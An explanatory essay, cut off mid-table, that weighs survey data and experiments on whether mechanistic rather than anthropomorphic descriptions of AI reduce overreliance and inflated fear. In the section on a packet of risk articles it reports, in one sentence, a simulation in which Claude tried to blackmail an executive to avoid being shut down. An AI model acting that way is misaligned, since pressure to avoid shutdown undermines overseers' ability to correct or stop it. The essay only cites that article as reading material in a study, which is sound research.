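# Can one public explanation of AI reduce both overreliance and inflated fear?

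## Overreliance, inflated fear and how experiments measure them

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some people accept wrong answers from LLMs, which researchers call overreliance. Others have an inflated fear of AI, believing it to be more dangerous than the evidence supports.

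Chatbot use and concern about AI are both common. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 American adults and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the concerned share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. Meanwhile, the share of American adults who have used a chatbot has risen from 33% in 2024 to about 49%, according to another Pew survey described in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). Average concern has therefore stayed about the same as more people have tried chatbots, though an average can hide people moving in opposite directions.

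A popular idea is that overreliance and inflated fear both come from believing there is a mind behind the text (mind attribution, for short). On this view, people form the belief because chatbots converse in ordinary language and do work that people usually do, and because journalists and engineers use anthropomorphic descriptions, which give AI human traits such as thinking, wanting or deciding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds decades of science fiction to these influences. The belief could lead people to defer to a chatbot as a knowledgeable colleague or to fear it as a creature with aims of its own. If that is right, one mechanistic description, meaning an account of what the system computes and how people built it, should correct both errors by removing the belief behind them.

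Published work supports parts of this idea. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) collects earlier work linking human-like technology to misplaced trust and overestimates of what it can do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists human-like language among the main causes of overreliance, and teaching people how AI works among the remedies. But *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) calls the premise that human-like descriptions change how people see AI a "largely unexamined assumption".

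There are also reasons, apart from experimental results, to doubt that one explanation can reduce both. People have limited time and attention, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, and may accept an answer because checking it takes effort. Someone can expect to lose a job to AI without believing that the software wants anything. Real incidents also justify some fear, so an explanation that removed all of it would go too far.

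### Accepting less and judging better

Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Discrimination is the percentage of right answers a person accepts minus the percentage of wrong answers they accept, so someone who accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones has a discrimination of 40 percentage points.

An invented example shows why all of these matter. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and users who reject an answer solve the problem themselves and get it right half the time. Ana accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Ben, who has read a warning about AI, accepts 70% of each. Carla, who has learned something about where the AI fails, accepts 90% of the right answers but only half of the wrong ones.

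| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solved after rejecting the AI | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72 | 18 | 5 | 77 |
| Ben | 56 | 14 | 15 | 71 |
| Carla | 72 | 10 | 9 | 81 |

Ben accepts fewer wrong answers than Ana, so a study that measured only overreliance would count the warning as a success. But he also rejects 24 of the AI's correct answers, so he ends up with six fewer correct answers than Ana. Carla gets more answers right than either of them, and one more than the AI working alone.

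If a user accepts a share *a* of the AI's right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones, the number correct out of 100 is 50 + 40*a* − 10*b*. Right answers are four times as common as wrong ones here, so reducing overreliance raises the number correct only if *b* falls by more than four times as many percentage points as *a*. If the AI were right only 20 times in 100, the weights on *a* and *b* would swap, and Ben's blanket suspicion would be wise.

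The answer also depends on the stakes. Ben accepts four fewer wrong AI answers than Ana but makes ten more mistakes of his own. He does better than her overall if accepting a wrong AI answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes roughly this point, treating overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

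Signal detection theory separates a person's threshold for accepting advice from their skill at telling right advice from wrong. Let *H* be the rate at which a person follows right advice and *F* the rate for wrong advice, and let *z* convert a rate into a position on the normal curve. Skill is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the threshold is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is negative for people inclined to accept advice. Ana and Ben both have a *d′* of zero, while Carla's is 1.28. The warning moved Ben's *c* from −1.28 to −0.52, so he became less inclined to accept advice but no better at telling which answers to doubt.

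Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this model to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time, close to the figure in the invented example. When people disagreed with the AI and it was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases; when they disagreed and it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. Since the AI was right in most disagreements, people erred in about 14 of every 100 cases by rejecting correct advice and in fewer than 3 by accepting wrong advice. In the hotel review task, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have done better by accepting its advice more often, even with no improvement in judgment. Several of these systems were simple classifiers rather than LLMs,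 and people may well be more willing to accept advice from a fluent chatbot. Still, the public's error is not always excessive acceptance.

The same problem turns up with LLM advice. In the experiment behind *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 American crowdworkers answered questions from a law school admission test, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad were about equally common. Among people who saw plain advice and had initially disagreed with it, 66% switched when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. Another group saw the same advice with coloured highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. Their acceptance of wrong advice fell to 38%, which looks like a clear improvement, but their acceptance of right advice fell to 52%. Discrimination went from 10 points to 14. Put those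 rates into the invented example and the total correct drops from about 71 to 67. (The fall on the right answers could be chance; the fall on the wrong ones probably isn't.)

A person who answers "B" after an AI suggests "B" might have chosen "B" anyway, so researchers commonly collect an answer before showing any advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this kind of multi-step design in 20 of them. Thirteen studies reported a separate figure for overreliance and only eight did so for underreliance, although some of the others captured it through related measures. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowdworkers, often for tasks they had little reason to care about.

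These measures require questions with known correct answers, such as a law school question. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance is harder to detect, and may matter more, in conversations about a marriage or a career, where no such answer exists.

### The missing answer key for fear

This difficulty is worse for fear. Surveys measure how worried people are, but researchers can't judge whether that level of worry is correct without comparing it with the level of danger.

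Fear of AI can sometimes be compared with a measured risk. Suppose an audit finds that 2 in 100 of a chatbot's answers about drug doses are dangerous, and a reader thinks the figure is 20 in 100. Her estimate is ten times the audited rate. Now suppose she also thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes a worldwide catastrophe this century. Nobody can audit that risk, and experts disagree widely about it. She would seem alarmist compared with an expert who puts it at 1%, but complacent compared with one who puts it at 20%. Comparing her estimate with the experts' average would show how far she is from expert opinion, but not how far she is from the truth. A claim that fear is inflated therefore means little without a stated benchmark.

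Pew's question on concern and excitement is even further from any benchmark, because respondents report only which feeling is stronger, not a probability. Someone mildly uneasy about spam and someone terrified of extinction can both choose "more concerned than excited". They may also have different technologies in mind. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in February 2026 what comes to mind first when they think of AI, the most common answer was chatbots, but about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

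Experimenters can partly get around this by giving two groups the same facts in different words and comparing how worried each group is afterwards. If the levels of worry differ, something other than the facts affected at least one group. The experiment cannot show which group's level of worry was more accurate, and both may be wrong.

A fall in average worry, like a fall in acceptance, is therefore not an improvement in itself. The ideal result would be a counterpart to Carla, someone whose fear of a poorly supported harm falls while their concern about a well-documented one stays the same or rises. To detect that, a researcher has to ask about several harms separately, because one general question about AI would blend them together.

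### Fear, risk, trust, liking and regulation

Fear, risk perception, trust, general feeling towards AI and support for regulation are different things, but studies often use one as a stand-in for another. Fear is an emotion. Risk perception is a judgment, accurate or not, of how likely or how serious a harm is, and a person can calmly judge a risk to be high. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to somebody or something because one expects good results. General feeling towards AI is how much a person likes or dislikes it overall. Support for regulation is a political preference.

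Measuring only people's discomfort with AI can overstate how much harm they expect from it. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% of American adults are uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who are comfortable. Yet Americans are split on whether AI will make patients better or worse off, and they are open to many uses provided a human reviews the result.

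Answers to questions about regulating AI also partly reflect people's views of government. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 40% expected AI to make society worse, 67% didn't trust the government to regulate it and 59% distrusted the companies. An explanation could therefore make someone more afraid of AI without increasing their support for regulation, because they doubt the regulator. Conversely, someone may want a human to have the final say on principle rather than out of fear. In *Human Trust in AI* (2026), a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch warns against treating all resistance to AI as irrational, since some of it reflects a concern for dignity or for control over one's own life.

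Trust is the measure that researchers most often confuse with behaviour. Raees and Papangelis note that people can trust a system highly because it agrees with them, and that people with no alternative can rely on a system they distrust. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, crowdworkers who were more frequent chatbot users rated the advice as more accurate and more helpful than others did, but their reliance on it was no different. From a questionnaire alone, researchers would have wrongly identified these frequent users as the people at risk of overreliance.

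People who worry about AI do not necessarily avoid it, and the same person can both rely on it too much and fear it too much. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 69% of American adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people, and 39% of LLM users thought they were growing too dependent on it for answers.

### Wording, content and practice

"Explaining AI" covers at least three treatments. A wording change states the same facts in different words, such as replacing "the chatbot decides what to tell you" with "the program computes a probability for each possible next word and selects one". A content change gives people different facts, for instance that lawyers once filed a court brief citing six cases that an LLM had made up. Practice means using the system and finding out which of its answers were wrong.

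Real explanations usually change the wording and add new information at the same time. The sentence about probabilities drops a human verb, but it also gives new information to many readers, who had assumed that the chatbot looks things up. If these readers then become more careful, the cause might be the missing verb or the new fact. To find out which, an experimenter has to change one while holding the other fixed. If overreliance and inflated fear share a single cause, the change in wording alone should produce a good part of the effect.

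Changing the wording may reduce overreliance less than it reduces mind attribution. To tell when to rely on a system, people need some clue to which answers are bad, and a change of verbs applies equally to every answer. Irlenbusch makes a related point about information in general: it helps only when people can use it to tell reliable systems from unreliable ones, to understand a relevant limit, or to see when to object. For example, learning that a model predicts words doesn't help a user identify its bad answers, because it produces the good ones the same way, but learning that it invents citations gives the user something to check.

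Berger and colleagues also examined 16 experimental conditions in which people saw reasons or highlighted evidence for a single AI judgment, and found no clear overall gain in discrimination. A public explanation of how LLMs work is more general, so this result doesn't settle whether one would help, but it does show that people can be shown an explanation and get no better at spotting mistakes.

### What an explanation could change

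To show that one explanation can reduce both overreliance and inflated fear, researchers would need to measure its effect on each. They would test reliance with both right and wrong AI answers, and compare fear against a named benchmark. Lower acceptance and lower worry would not be enough, because a reader who wrongly concludes that AI is useless will also accept less of what it produces and probably fear it less.

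An explanation could also reduce one error while increasing the other. Some people who are told that a chatbot is just a program following mathematical rules may worry less and so check its answers less, partly because programs are known for calculating correctly. Telling people about its failures may make them check more but also worry more. Either effect would make it harder to use a single text for the whole public, and a study that measured only the error that fell would miss the rise in the other.

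An explanation may also change neither overreliance nor fear. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which attempts to improve people's reliance on AI helped, five in which they did harm and six with no clear effect, so disappointing results are common in this field. A study that finds no clear effect may still have missed a real one. In one version of the GPT-4o experiment, the researchers left the final answer out of the advice so that people had to work it out. The ratio of right advice accepted to wrong advice accepted rose from 1.17 to 1.54, a sizeable gain if it is real, but with about 100 people in each group the researchers could not rule out chance.

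## Descriptions of AI rewritten without human terms

Two large experiments have tested the effect of removing language about thinking, wanting and deciding from descriptions of AI while keeping the facts the same as far as possible. One measured trust in AI products, and the other measured blame, worry about losing control of AI, and several other opinions.

### Trust in sixteen invented products

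Inie, Druga and colleagues began this line of work with *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). Critics had long warned that human terms make people trust software too much, but the researchers knew of no study that had tested this with descriptions of AI products. They sorted the terms into four categories. Terms for thinking say that a system knows, believes or decides. Terms for agency say that it collects, monitors or chooses on its own initiative. Biological metaphors describe it as having neurons, synapses or a brain, and terms for communication describe users asking it things and the system telling them things. The categories overlap, since "deciding" suggests both thought and agency.

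The researchers then invented 16 products and wrote two short pitches for each, one anthropomorphic and one mechanistic. In the anthropomorphic pitch for a restaurant app called re-Commender, the app understands a user's dining preferences, remembers past ratings and figures out which coupons the user might like. In the mechanistic pitch, the app creates a model of the user's dining inclinations, stores the ratings and extracts the coupons.

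Participants saw pairs of products of the same type, such as two drones or two language tutors, with one product in each wording, and had to pick one from each pair. Some chose the product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, some chose the one they thought would give its users better output, and some made both choices. The 954 participants, recruited online, came mostly from South Africa and the UK.

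People might prefer a restaurant app to a stock-trading app however they are described, so the researchers randomly chose which product in each pair got the anthropomorphic pitch. A popular product would then help each wording about equally often, and if wording made no difference, people would choose the anthropomorphic version about half the time.

When people chose a product for their own use, they picked the one described in human terms 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51.0%. When they chose the product with better output, the figure was 50.9%. Neither differs from half by more than chance could explain. A 51% share means that human terms raised a product's chance of being picked by about two percentage points, from 49% to 51%. Allowing for chance, the counts fit anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about five.

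### Where human terms did seem to matter

The overall average could hide opposite effects on different products. Inie and colleagues ran the experiment twice, changing which category of human terms was used for each type of product. The table shows how often participants chose the anthropomorphic version for their own use, as a share of all such choices, calculated from the study's counts.

| Product type | Human terms, first study | Share | Human terms, second study | Share |
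|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender apps | Thinking | 57% | Agency | 54% |
| Personal assistants | Thinking | 56% | Agency | 56% |
| Self-driving vehicles | Agency | 52% | Biological | 49% |
| Military drones | Agency | 43% | Biological | 50% |
| Legal advice | Biological | 47% | Communication | 50% |
| Health diagnosis | Biological | 48% | Communication | 52% |
| Tutors | Communication | 52% | Thinking | 47% |
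| Shopping apps | Communication | 51% | Thinking | 53% |

Human terms helped the recommender apps and personal assistants in both studies, even though the terms differed between studies. When the two studies are combined, each result narrowly remains significant after correcting for testing eight product types. People may like the idea of an assistant that understands them, though this doesn't explain why the shopping apps, which also learned a customer's tastes, showed no such pattern. For the personal assistants, the advantage disappeared when people judged which product would give better output, so they may have liked the anthropomorphic assistant more without thinking it more competent.

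For drones, the first study found the opposite, a preference for the mechanistic version. But the anthropomorphic version of one drone patrols enemy waters autonomously, while in the mechanistic version somebody positions it there. A reader could reasonably take these as different facts about who controls a military machine, so the preference may not be a reaction to wording at all.

Inie and colleagues also report that people seemed to prefer the anthropomorphic version of one legal product, JurisDecide, and the mechanistic version of its rival, Judy. The counts suggest that more people chose these versions because more people saw them. The two products always appeared together in opposite wordings, and 346 people saw this combination while 274 saw the reverse. The 346 split exactly evenly between the two products. The same imbalance affects the researchers' overall test of whether the product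 mattered, so the results for recommender apps and personal assistants are better evidence that it did.

Age was the only personal characteristic with a statistically significant link to people's choices, and the evidence for it is weak. People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred anthropomorphic versions and people over 65 mechanistic ones, but Inie and colleagues point out that these groups contained only 26 and 37 people. There is no obvious reason for preferences to reverse at 66. The researchers tested five characteristics against two measures of trust, and one result this close to the threshold (*p* = 0.048) is roughly what chance would produce in ten tests.

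### What a forced choice can hide

Given the chance to explain their choices, many participants said they distrusted both products and had picked the lesser evil. The experiment therefore measured which product people trusted more, not how much they trusted either. If human terms had made both products in a pair seem more trustworthy, the share of people choosing each one might not have changed.

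Some participants misunderstood the mechanistic versions. The researchers had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching" in the description of an email app called Cameron, and one participant said they would trust the app with their data more than any AI. Another expected a legal product to be more accurate because they thought it did not use neural networks. It did use them, but the mechanistic pitch called them "weighted networks". These comments were few and optional, so they do not show how common the mistake was. But they suggest that a mechanistic description could increase overreliance, because people who are wary of AI may be less cautious if they don't recognise it.

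The mechanistic pitches also often contained human terms, because Inie and colleagues removed only one category of them at a time. In the first study, both pitches for a self-driving truck included the claim that it never gets tired or distracted. A stricter rewrite might have had a larger effect.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI that differed in little more than the label, on the theory that trust implies goodwill while reliability implies only performance. They then asked about AI that assists drivers. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for how much to blame the AI when things went wrong (3.50 and 3.52 out of 5) and were equally willing to use it. The "trustworthy" group agreed more that such AI would be easy to learn to use and that it cares about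 our well-being. As Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge, the text had said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so participants may have been repeating it. If the answers were sincere, the "trustworthy" label led people to attribute more of a mind to the AI without changing how much they blamed it or how willing they were to use it.

### The same articles in two wordings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou, Sophie Hao, Sunoo Park and Tal Linzen, describes a test with longer texts than the very short product pitches and questions that relate more closely to fear. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 people in the United States, looking for readers without a background in computing or AI, and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test.

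Each participant read a packet of three articles, seven or eight pages in all. The LLM packets contained an explainer from the internet company Cloudflare, a feature from *MIT Technology Review* and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. The other packets were about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. The researchers chose articles they considered neutral towards AI, so that readers would not react to an article's opinion of the technology.

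They then produced two versions of each packet using two editing rules. The first replaced verbs that suggest a person with verbs that don't, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. The second presented the system as a tool instead of an actor, so that people use AI to produce content instead of AI crafting it. For example, in both versions of the LLM packet, the reader learns that nobody fully understands LLMs, but the wording is "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the anthropomorphic version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the mechanistic one.

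The editing sometimes changed the facts. The anthropomorphic packet describes an OpenAI team working out how to stop a hypothetical superintelligence from going rogue, while the mechanistic packet describes the same team researching ways to get predictable and reliable outcomes from very advanced models. The second version removes a frightening possibility as well as a human term. But this change should have increased the difference between the packets' effects on fear, so it cannot explain why the researchers found so little difference.

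Both versions of the packet report that o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad and that GPT-4's abilities surprised the people who built it. A reader of the mechanistic version would therefore have had little reason to think LLMs weak or harmless. Including these claims in both versions makes the experiment a better test of wording, but a poorer guide to what a full public explanation might do, because that would also describe how LLMs fail.

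### Questions before and after reading

Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, and said how strongly they agreed that humans could lose control of AI. They also gave their views on whether AI would replace people such as doctors and teachers, how well testing can make AI safe, and whether AI is good or bad for society. The researchers compared how much each group's answers changed.

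Participants rated AI's effect on society before and after receiving an LLM packet, on a five-point scale on which higher is more positive. By chance, those who received the anthropomorphic packet started with a higher average, 2.20, than those who received the mechanistic one, 1.84. Afterwards the averages were 2.33 and 1.97, so both groups had risen by 0.13 points. A researcher who had asked only afterwards might have concluded that human terms make people like AI more.

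Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here the hypotheses are that the wording made no difference and that it made some. A Bayes factor of 8 for no effect means the data were eight times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made some. The researchers treated values below 3 as inconclusive, 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

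| Outcome | LLMs and recommendation systems combined | LLMs only | Recommendation systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaming the user | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Blaming the developer | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Blaming the AI system | 7.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Loss of human control | 7.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Job replacement, all questions | 9.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 8.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Effect on society | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

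The table gives Bayes factors for no effect. With both technologies combined, there was moderate evidence for no effect on every outcome shown. When the six questions about replacing people are counted separately, the same was true of 12 of the 13 outcomes. The exception was the question of whether AI would match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought it would rose from 30% to 34% after the anthropomorphic LLM packet, with no such rise after the mechanistic one. That is weak evidence, and with this many comparisons, one or two such differences are likely to occur by chance.

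Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues for avoiding human terms for a common reason, that responsibility looks more ambiguous if a system "decided" something than if a company configured and deployed it. Yet readers of the anthropomorphic packets did not shift blame away from developers. Everyone judged the same descriptions of harm, however, and only the background reading differed, so writing that the AI "decided" in the description of the harm itself could still affect whom people blame.

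### How much evidence there is for no effect

The evidence is weaker for LLMs alone. Seven of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect, and the other six were inconclusive. Those six included loss of human control, the experiment's closest measure of fear of AI. Agreement that humans could lose control fell by 0.29 points after the anthropomorphic LLM packet and by 0.41 after the mechanistic one. (It fell in every group because the later questions described more extreme possibilities.) This 0.12-point gap is in the direction critics of human terms would predict, but judging from the published averages and *p*-value, the true gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.3 points.

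For recommendation systems, the gap was 0.06 points in the opposite direction. Combining the technologies cancelled these two small differences, which partly explains why the combined result looks so close to zero. Both differences may be due to chance. But when Hou and colleagues compared the two technologies directly on this outcome, the result was inconclusive, so the experiment has not ruled out that human terms matter for LLMs and not for film recommendations.

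A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. They described the possible effects with a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the scale's width. On a five-point scale that is half a point, so an effect of 0.5 points would have been unremarkable, though that is a large effect to expect from a change of verbs. If the true effect were 0.1 points, the results would look much more like "no effect" than like the effects the researchers expected.

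Hou and colleagues reran the analysis with a curve half as wide and describe their conclusions as broadly unchanged. The evidence nearly always pointed in the same direction but was much weaker. With the original curve, 17 of the 26 comparisons for the separate technologies gave at least moderate evidence for no effect, but only five did with the narrower one. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large immediate effects but much weaker evidence against small ones.

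### A packet of articles about catastrophe

To check whether anything people read in half an hour could change their views of AI, the researchers gave a fifth group, 97 people in the final sample, three unedited articles about its dangers. The first was an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation. The second was a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google to warn about AI. The third, from the AI company Anthropic, described a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Earlier experiments with risk messages had suggested that such material could change people's views.

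After reading, people thought worse of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for a change) and had less faith in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). There was moderate evidence that they did not change how much they blamed users or developers, or their overall view of job replacement. The results for the other eight outcomes were inconclusive.

The result for job replacement may hide changes in opposite directions. The share who thought AI would put human experts out of work rose by nine percentage points, while the share who would want an AI system to manage their medical treatment fell by six. Neither change is conclusive on its own. But a frightening article could plausibly make people expect more from AI while wanting it less, and those changes would partly cancel out in an average of the two answers.

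Hou and colleagues analysed the risk packet by comparing readers' answers before and after reading it, without a control group. However, the questions about blame, loss of control and safety testing changed between the two rounds. For instance, people first rated whether testing can eliminate flaws in an AI system, and afterwards whether it can prevent unexpected outcomes. A fall in the average might only mean that the later questions were harder to agree with.

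The other four groups answered the same questions, so their changes can serve as a rough comparison.

| Average change after reading | LLM, anthropomorphic | LLM, mechanistic | Recommendation, anthropomorphic | Recommendation, mechanistic | Risk articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans could lose control | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| Faith in safety testing | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
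| Positive view of AI's effect on society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |

Faith in safety testing rose in all four neutral groups and fell only among readers of the risk articles, so the change in questions does not explain the fall. Comparing the groups also changes the result for loss of control. The study's own before-and-after test was inconclusive because agreement on this question fell by only 0.14 points among readers of the risk articles, but it fell by much more in every other group. Readers of the risk articles ended up about half a point more worried about losing control than people who had read about recommendation systems, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They were also about 0.2 points more worried than readers of the LLM packets, though that difference is less certain. The risk articles therefore probably raised this fear, and the before-and-after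 test missed it.

The same row compares content with wording better than the risk packet does, and it shows that the subject of the articles mattered more than whether the systems in them "thought" or "processed". The LLM packets reduced agreement that humans could lose control by an average of 0.35 points, and the recommendation packets reduced it by 0.72. That gap of 0.37 is about three times as large as the biggest difference between two wordings of the same packet. The LLM articles described a technology whose makers do not fully understand it and worry about its risks, while the recommendation articles were mostly about shopping and films. People may also have had a different technology in mind when they answered.

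Hou and colleagues similarly suggest, based on the risk packet, that substance may matter more than style. That packet is weaker support because it differed from the others in several ways. It covered other subjects, took an openly alarmed view, quoted a famous scientist and was itself full of human terms. Nobody rewrote it in mechanistic terms, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its facts from the effect of its sentences about AI systems that deceive and scheme.

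### Whether readers picked up the human terms

Both before and after reading, participants also wrote a few sentences describing a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot. An LLM counted the human terms in each description, and the researchers checked 100 of its counts by hand, finding them largely accurate. If anthropomorphic articles lead readers to describe AI the same way, the habit could spread from journalists to the public and back.

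There was strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 18) that the wording made no difference to how readers of the LLM packets wrote. The result for recommendation systems was inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues also report strong evidence that the risk articles made people use more human terms, but their Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own threshold of 3 and far short of the 10 they require for "strong". In the next paragraph they describe a larger value, 2.893, as weak evidence, so either the number or the word must be a mistake. The tables of Bayes factors in the appendix do not show which, because they omit the writing task. The second picture also showed a different conversation from the first, which might have changed people's descriptions regardless of what they had read. Until Hou and colleagues correct the number or the word, the experiment gives little reason to believe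 that alarming articles make people talk about AI in more human terms.

### Beliefs and behaviour that went unmeasured

Neither large experiment asked participants whether they thought AI has a mind. The theory has two steps, in which human terms lead people to attribute minds to AI, and this belief increases trust and fear. An experiment that finds no effect on trust or fear could mean that either step fails. The writing task weakly suggests that the first step fails, since the LLM packets' wording did not affect how readers described a chatbot. Dorsch and Deroy's result suggests that the second fails, if participants answered sincerely. People may attribute minds to chatbots mainly because chatbots hold conversations with them, in which case editing an article would do little to change that belief. A stronger treatment might still reduce it, along with the resulting overreliance and inflated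 fear.

Human terms may also have less effect in neutral articles. Saying that a restaurant app "remembers" a rating is unlikely to frighten anyone, but saying that a model "chose" to blackmail somebody might, and a mechanistic account of the same event could come across quite differently. An experiment that rewrote only neutral articles cannot show whether rewriting alarming ones would change how readers react.

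The evidence on overreliance is even more indirect. The products that Inie and colleagues described did not exist, so participants had no output to accept or reject. Hou and colleagues asked for opinions about AI in general, and such opinions can differ from how people use AI. Neither experiment could have found a change in discrimination, because neither gave people right and wrong answers to tell apart.

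Another reason to be careful with the mechanistic LLM packet is that it may have been harder to understand. The researchers excluded 38 of its 200 readers from the final sample, compared with 25 of the 200 who read the anthropomorphic version. The difference could be chance, but sentences in which no one performs the action are often harder to follow, and a public explanation helps only the people who understand it. Because the final sample leaves out those who failed the reading test, the results describe attentive readers.

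Hou and colleagues write that the true effect may be too small to detect with 815 participants, that it may build up over repeated exposure, and that even a small shift could matter when millions of people read about AI. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues found anthropomorphic descriptions of AI in 88% of the news articles they examined and in 74% of research abstracts from a leading conference on language technology. About nine in ten of Hou's participants had already used a chatbot. After that much exposure, one more packet written in human terms may add very little, and a single mechanistic packet may not be enough to undo the effects of what came before.

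Such effects could build up over years or fade within a day of reading each article, and an experiment that takes 38 minutes on average cannot show which. Finding out would mean giving people one kind of wording for months. But effects that depend on months of exposure are little help to anyone hoping to correct the public's views with a single explanation. Most people will read an explanation of AI once, if at all, and few will read eight pages of it. A single sitting is therefore a fair test, and the conditions favored finding an effect, since the researchers paid people to read closely and asked for their opinions straight afterwards.

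## Videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions

Replacing human terms in neutral articles barely changed readers' opinions of AI. A video whose narrator tells people outright what an LLM is should have more effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested one video presenting LLMs as machines, one as tools and one as companions. In the first study, they asked viewers what they believed and felt about LLMs. In the second, they measured how often new viewers accepted an AI's answers.

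The machine video is close to the kind of public explanation that might correct both overreliance and inflated fear. People who watched it felt more positive about LLMs than people who watched nothing, and in the second study its viewers were warier of answers that contradicted themselves. These results are much weaker evidence that the video reduced both errors than they first appear.

### Three stances and three scripts

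Chen and colleagues based the videos on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from what the thing is made of and the causes acting on it. Someone taking the design stance works from what it was built to do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and works out what such an agent would do.

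An engineer could in principle predict a chess program's next move by tracing the currents through the chip. A user can predict that the undo button will take back a move, because somebody designed it to. The program's opponent can usually predict its moves best by supposing that it wants to win and knows her queen is undefended. She can suppose this without believing that the program feels anything, because she is using the supposition to predict what it will do.

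The machine video represents the physical stance. The narrator explains that LLMs "simply predict what word comes next", add that word to the text and repeat. The narrator uses the unfinished sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." to show how the earlier words make "beach" or "mountains" likely, and how picking among several probable words can lead to different answers to the same question.

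The tool video represents the design stance. Its narrator calls LLMs "a versatile tool for many different applications" and lists uses such as summarising text and practising for interviews. Viewers also get advice on using LLMs, such as making requests specific and asking again if the result is unsatisfactory. The companion video represents the intentional stance. Its narrator compares talking to an LLM to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and ends by calling LLMs "social and intelligent beings".

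The videos match Dennett's stances only loosely. Word prediction describes what the software does rather than the physics of the hardware, and the intentional stance doesn't require a program to care about anyone. But the videos represent three common ways of talking about LLMs. All three last less than five minutes and have the same narrator, a similar introduction and a section on how LLMs learn from large amounts of text. The LLM appears as a labelled box in the machine and tool videos and as a robot in the companion video.

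The videos differ in facts as well as wording, so they cannot show the effect of wording alone. Even the machine video uses human terms for LLMs, such as "learn" and "pay attention". The narrator does not mention in any of the three videos that LLMs get facts wrong.

### Half a point more mind

In November 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 470 American adults who had no background in computer science and said they knew little about AI. Each person watched one of the three videos or none, with about a quarter in each group. Everyone then rated how capable LLMs are of 40 things, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired, on a scale from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable).

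The researchers divided the 40 capacities into three groups, putting capacities in the same group if their ratings tended to rise and fall together. They called the groups cognitive, emotional and physiological. Despite its name, the emotional group includes having intentions, free will and self-awareness, which probably matter more to a fear of rogue AI than the capacity to feel happy.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | All other participants |
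|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
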